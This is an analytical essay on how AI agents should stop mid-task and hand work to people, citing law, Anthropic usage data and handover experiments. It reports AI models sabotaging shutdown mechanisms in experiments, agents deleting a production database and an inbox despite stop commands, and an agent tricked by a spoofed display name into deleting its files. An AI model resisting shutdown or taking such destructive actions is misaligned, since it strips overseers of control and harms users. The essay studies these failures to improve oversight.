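The law gives little guidance on how an AI agent should stop partway through a task. The EU's AI Act requires that a person can bring a high-risk AI system to "a halt in a safe state" but never defines the phrase, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents on AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

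An agent has no single off switch. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips they run on and the power supply. Different firms often control them. If the model's developer stops the model at account 600, the agent's program may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued. If the company cuts the connection to the new payment system, the old system may still accept changes. Intervening at any of the six places doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

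Perez proposes that whoever controls each of these places must stay able to stop the agent there, under a plan that binds all of them before the agent starts work. Regulators could order an emergency stop, but the order would have to limit disruption to other users, expire after a short time and set conditions for resuming.

A second layer of the proposal covers stops that fail. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running without the AI system. This division of labour seems right, because an agent cannot guarantee a service that must continue when the agent itself fails.

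Such a duty would be demanding. If staff at the payment company posted the held payments by hand, at two minutes each, the 1,800 payments from the first three hours would take 60 hours of work. Another 600 arrive every hour, so the company would need 20 people just to keep up with those. It would probably have to post wages and rent first and let the rest wait, or keep the old system ready to take all the accounts back.

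According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft do not require developers to build a way to stop a running system, although Microsoft's calls for a description of how to roll one back.

Developers' guidance for their models addresses the problem more directly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude advises the model to keep working productively while it waits for an answer, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. It also says that pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly told models to keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse. This advice is sensible just before an irreversible step, but for an agent that has stopped at account 600, it helps only if somebody made a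 checkpoint.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

Software has some large advantages over a car or an aircraft. The company can copy both payment systems and let the agent rehearse the whole move on the copies as often as it likes, whereas a drive on a real motorway can't be repeated under exactly the same conditions. A rehearsal might well have exposed the mismatch before any customer's money was involved. Engineers can also inject faults, such as a lost connection at account 317, and check what the agent leaves behind.

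A stopped AI agent also usually leaves a less urgent problem than a failed autopilot does. An aircraft that has lost its autopilot is still moving, while a half-moved account with no payments due can be left for a day. Each minute after the agent stops often adds almost nothing to the total risk, and the designer can sometimes ensure this by postponing the irreversible steps.

Agents are worse off in another respect, because they rarely have anything comparable to a car's ODD. An ODD for the migration agent could specify the types of account, the currencies, the maximum rate of payments and the hours when staff are on duty. It would be much harder to write one for a general assistant that may book a flight in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls the ODD a useful precedent but adds that the limits must also cover the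 task, the tools and the robot's own body. It also warns that evidence of safety can lapse when a developer updates the model.

Measured failure rates for AI agents are even scarcer. Aviation regulators set numerical targets for losing an automatic landing system near the ground, but Perez cites a review of 30 agents in use, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests. Without measured failure rates, the company cannot tell whether the agent damages one in 100 accounts when moving them back, the rate assumed in the table, or one in ten. At one in ten, undoing the 600 moves would damage 60 accounts.

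Other drivers can also see a stopped car's hazard lights and go round it, whereas other programs may keep sending payments to a record that a stopped agent has left half closed. A company that runs 50 copies of the agent also faces the problem Waymo had in the blackout, since one fault can stop them all at once.

### The case for a plain halt

There is a good argument for simply cutting an agent off instead of having it choose carefully among several planned fallbacks.

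A plain halt is easy to build and test. An engineer can trigger it at a thousand random moments and check whether any change reaches the payment systems afterwards. Testing a fallback that undoes the work is far harder, because it has to succeed from every half-finished state, including ones nobody anticipated.

A plain halt also doesn't rely on the judgement that may have failed. If the agent's totals are wrong because it misread the records, it will use the same misreading to decide whether to undo or finish the task. The Cruise robotaxi made this kind of mistake when it pulled over because it had misjudged the collision.

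A rule with exceptions also gives a mistaken agent a reason to continue. An agent that may take "one more step" to reach a safe state can describe almost any step that way. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those situations were artificial, but in a more realistic benchmark that Perez also cites, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, which is still far too high for anyone to rely on the agent's consent.

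The main objection to a plain halt is that it can come at a bad moment, such as after the agent has redirected a customer's payments but before it has closed the old record. Databases partly solve this problem because they can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Two separate payment systems don't share such a guarantee, but a short conventional program could do a similar job. At 200 accounts an hour, each move takes 18 seconds. When the halt comes, the program could cut off the agent at once, take up to 30 seconds to finish or reverse the move in progress, and then lock both systems against further moves. Engineers can test this program thoroughly because it follows fixed steps and only ever handles one account.

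The halt also needs protection against misuse. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator's rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A halt that only stops work would have limited the damage to some lost time. Even so, the company should check who is giving a halt order before acting on it.

For the payment company, a plain halt with a short clean-up program is probably the best default, provided the agent leaves irreversible steps until last. Staff would then have the freeze and the reversing actions as tools, and would still have to find out where the extra £1,840 came from.

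## Handing an AI agent's unfinished work to a person

When an AI agent stops, a person usually has to decide what happens next. In the account migration, an employee might approve a single action, such as closing one old record, or answer a question, such as whether the £1,840 mismatch is serious enough to stop for. Or they might take over at account 600 and finish the job. Taking over is more work than approving an action with one click, because the employee has to find out what the agent has done to 600 accounts.

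The best data on approvals and questions come from Anthropic, an AI company that can observe how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. There is much less evidence on takeovers.

### Approving a single action

Claude Code originally requested permission by default before every command and file change. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably routine and deserve approval, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

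To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
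|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so the people added almost nothing.

Anthropic was promoting a product, and testers in an artificial environment had no files of their own to lose. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss because the environment was just as artificial at the start. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the commands.

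Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But a plan also comes before the work starts and describes the whole job, whereas the 60th command of a session can look harmless by itself. For the migration, it would probably be better for an employee to approve the order of work and the point of no return than to approve 1,000 account closures separately.

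Claude Code falls back to manual approvals if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user then becomes the backup just after the agent has repeatedly tried actions that looked risky. They may be more alert than someone who has clicked through 50 requests, but they may also have left the room. Being able to leave is part of the automated check's appeal. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with manual approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

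### Questions and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

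Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how much trouble they miss. They may also set longer tasks, which give them more time to interrupt in each turn.

In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 7%, they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the result, which is a mild and voluntary kind of takeover.

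On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude classified the reasons, so that figure is approximate.

A good question is easier to handle than a permission request because the person learns what the agent is unsure about. But the agent will only ask if it is unsure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by how the interaction between person and AI system broke down. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An alert driver can take over a car in less than nine seconds, but nobody had warned this user which command mattered.

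In another incident, an agent began deleting the contents of a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The collection contains only reported incidents, so it can't show how common such failures are. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company has set up the agent, as well as on the model.

The person may also have several agents to look after. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary. If each of four agents asks a question every 20 minutes, and each question takes five minutes to read and answer, the engineer is fully occupied. With a fifth agent, questions would start to queue, as requests did when Waymo's cars all asked for help in the blackout.

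### Taking over half-finished work

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how well people finish a job an agent left half done. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested agents that built on other agents' code, but left out people because including them would have required many developers.

The closest experiment with people is *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second one took or to the quality of the code.

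That is reassuring about the code, but it is weak evidence about work left by an interrupted agent. The first developers were in charge throughout and handed over a finished feature, and the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

Experiments in which one agent takes over from another show what information a successor needs. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and gave the unfinished work to a second agent. The successor received the files alone, the files with a full log of the first agent's actions, or the files with one of two kinds of short notes. They tested three models as the successor.

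The full log reduced the successor's median number of steps by 57–59%, while the notes reduced it by 20–46%. The effect on success was smaller. When the same model did both halves of the job, it solved 46% of the tasks from the files alone, 51% with either kind of notes and 53% with the log.

A person would probably have more trouble with the log than an agent does. The log added about 80,000 characters, or some 13,000 words, to what the successor had to read at the start. At 240 words a minute, a person would need nearly an hour to read that. The structured notes added about 2,800 characters, which would take two minutes.

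In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already solved the problem when it was interrupted, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. A person who assumes that interrupted work must be faulty could easily break a working solution. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) points out that the most recent messages can omit earlier decisions and completed steps, such as a payment that nobody should make twice.

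Better controls make people feel more able to step in. In a user study in *Task-State Governance* (2026), participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with a system for pausing, editing and resuming an agent's task, and 4.63 when they could only talk to the agent. Participants watched a replay of the same recorded run in both cases, so the study measured their confidence rather than their ability to recover the task.

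### Whether people keep the skills

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose the skills they will need when automation fails. The best-known recent evidence from AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

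The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study can't establish it, because the patients and the workload also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain.

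One of the study's own figures gives some reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors with AI help found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If only unaided skill had declined, one might expect the AI to make up for the loss. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without AI.

A later Norwegian trial removed the AI again and found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and counted those that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

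| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's before-and-after change was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Still, the results weaken the case that a few months of AI assistance erodes an established skill.

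There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. The assisted group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

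The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a person would need to take over from a faulty agent. The unassisted programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

Access to the assistant was randomized, so the experiment is good evidence that access to AI caused the lower scores. It measured learning within about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap lasts or whether experts lose what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require less thought from the user, but the experiment did not test this.

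How people use AI seems to matter. The four programmers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect the people rather than how they used AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another randomised experiment, with 211 participants, in which access to AI raised later unaided scores. The gains were largest among those who used it to explain ideas.

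People may also cope badly when help suddenly disappears. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants solved fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three. Those participants solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for participants who never had the assistant.

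The groups in that experiment may have differed in ability, because the rules for excluding weak participants worked less well when AI was supplying the answers. A second experiment corrected this and found a smaller gap, 71% versus 77%, with no significant difference in skipping. Solving fraction problems for a small fee is very different from working on a company's payment system, but the participants lost the AI's help abruptly, much as a person does in a handover.

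The person may not remember the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 48% of students who had used AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of those who had worked without it. An employee who did something else while an agent worked has even less to remember.

### What to put in a handover

A usable handover therefore can't assume that the person has been following along. KC and Budathoki's structured notes had fixed fields, including ones for changed files, test results, remaining uncertainties and the risks of undoing the work. The person also needs to know what is still running. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that stopping or taking over from an agent works well only if the system handles actions already in progress.

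Two further items concern time: how long the person has, and what will happen if nobody answers. For the account migration, the whole message could be this short:

| | Handover at 4 p.m. on Friday |
|---|---|
| Done | The agent has moved accounts 1 to 600 and has not touched the other 400. The totals last agreed at account 550. |
| Uncertain | The total is £1,840 too high. Account 600 may be counted twice, every moved account may be faulty, or the check may be wrong. |
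| Still running | Customers are still making payments on all 1,000 accounts. The agent has stopped moving accounts and can now only read records. |
| Time available | If every moved account is faulty, about 60 payments an hour are going wrong. Please decide by 5 p.m. |
| If nobody answers | At 5 p.m. a separate program will start moving the 600 accounts back. This takes three hours and may damage about six accounts. The payments manager approved this step before the job began. Reply "hold" to prevent it. |

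The "uncertain" row lists three possible causes because a successor given a single confident diagnosis could repeat the agent's mistake. KC and Budathoki likewise told their successors to treat the notes as evidence to check. The message should also link to the full log and the last checkpoint for anyone who has time to read them.

### If nobody answers

The last row matters most because it covers the case in which no competent person is available to take over. Such a person could reconstruct any other row if it were missing, though it would take time. Simply waiting is also a fallback, since the agent stops and leaves everything as it is, but nobody has assessed whether that is safe for the hours or days it may last.

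Suppose the handover arrives at 4 p.m. on Friday, after the employee has gone home, and the employee returns 65 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday. If every moved account is faulty and payments continue at the same rate, waiting until then produces 3,900 wrong payments. Freezing the accounts instead would make 39,000 payments late. Waiting one hour and then moving the accounts back produces about 150 wrong payments and damages six accounts.

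If the employee had answered after ten minutes and fixed the fault at once, waiting would have led to only ten wrong payments, and moving everything back would have been a mistake. The best fallback depends on how long the person is away, which the agent doesn't know at 4 p.m. A deadline gives the person a chance to answer and limits the damage if they don't. Similarly, under UN Regulation No. 157, automated cars must stop by themselves if the driver doesn't respond.

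The deadline should depend on how quickly harm accumulates. Someone with authority should approve the default action in advance, because the agent's judgement may be at fault. A "hold" reply should also expire, because an employee may send it from a phone and forget about it, leaving the work unattended again.

For some jobs, waiting is the right default. The handover should then include this and the reason, for example that no customer depends on the copied accounts yet.

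### Work that can wait

Much of an agent's work can safely wait for hours, unlike the control of a moving car or aircraft. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its business customers. A coding agent often works on a separate copy of a program, and its changes take effect only when someone accepts them. If it stops overnight with a question, the developer can read the log in the morning, run the tests and ask a colleague. Even a developer with rusty skills has time to look things up.

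Anthropic also found that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. That is a small share of single actions, but a long job contains many of them. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a job of 100 actions would be:

**1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%**

Irreversible steps are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers. Many long jobs will therefore contain none. A company can often identify the risky jobs in advance and schedule the handover before the first irreversible step.

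Waiting has drawbacks even then. Colleagues may change the same program overnight, a temporary login may expire, and the developer may forget why they wanted the change. These problems are usually small compared with those caused by a rushed takeover, and a good handover message reduces them further. A good message can't make waiting safer for a live payment system, because customers keep making payments while the employee reads.
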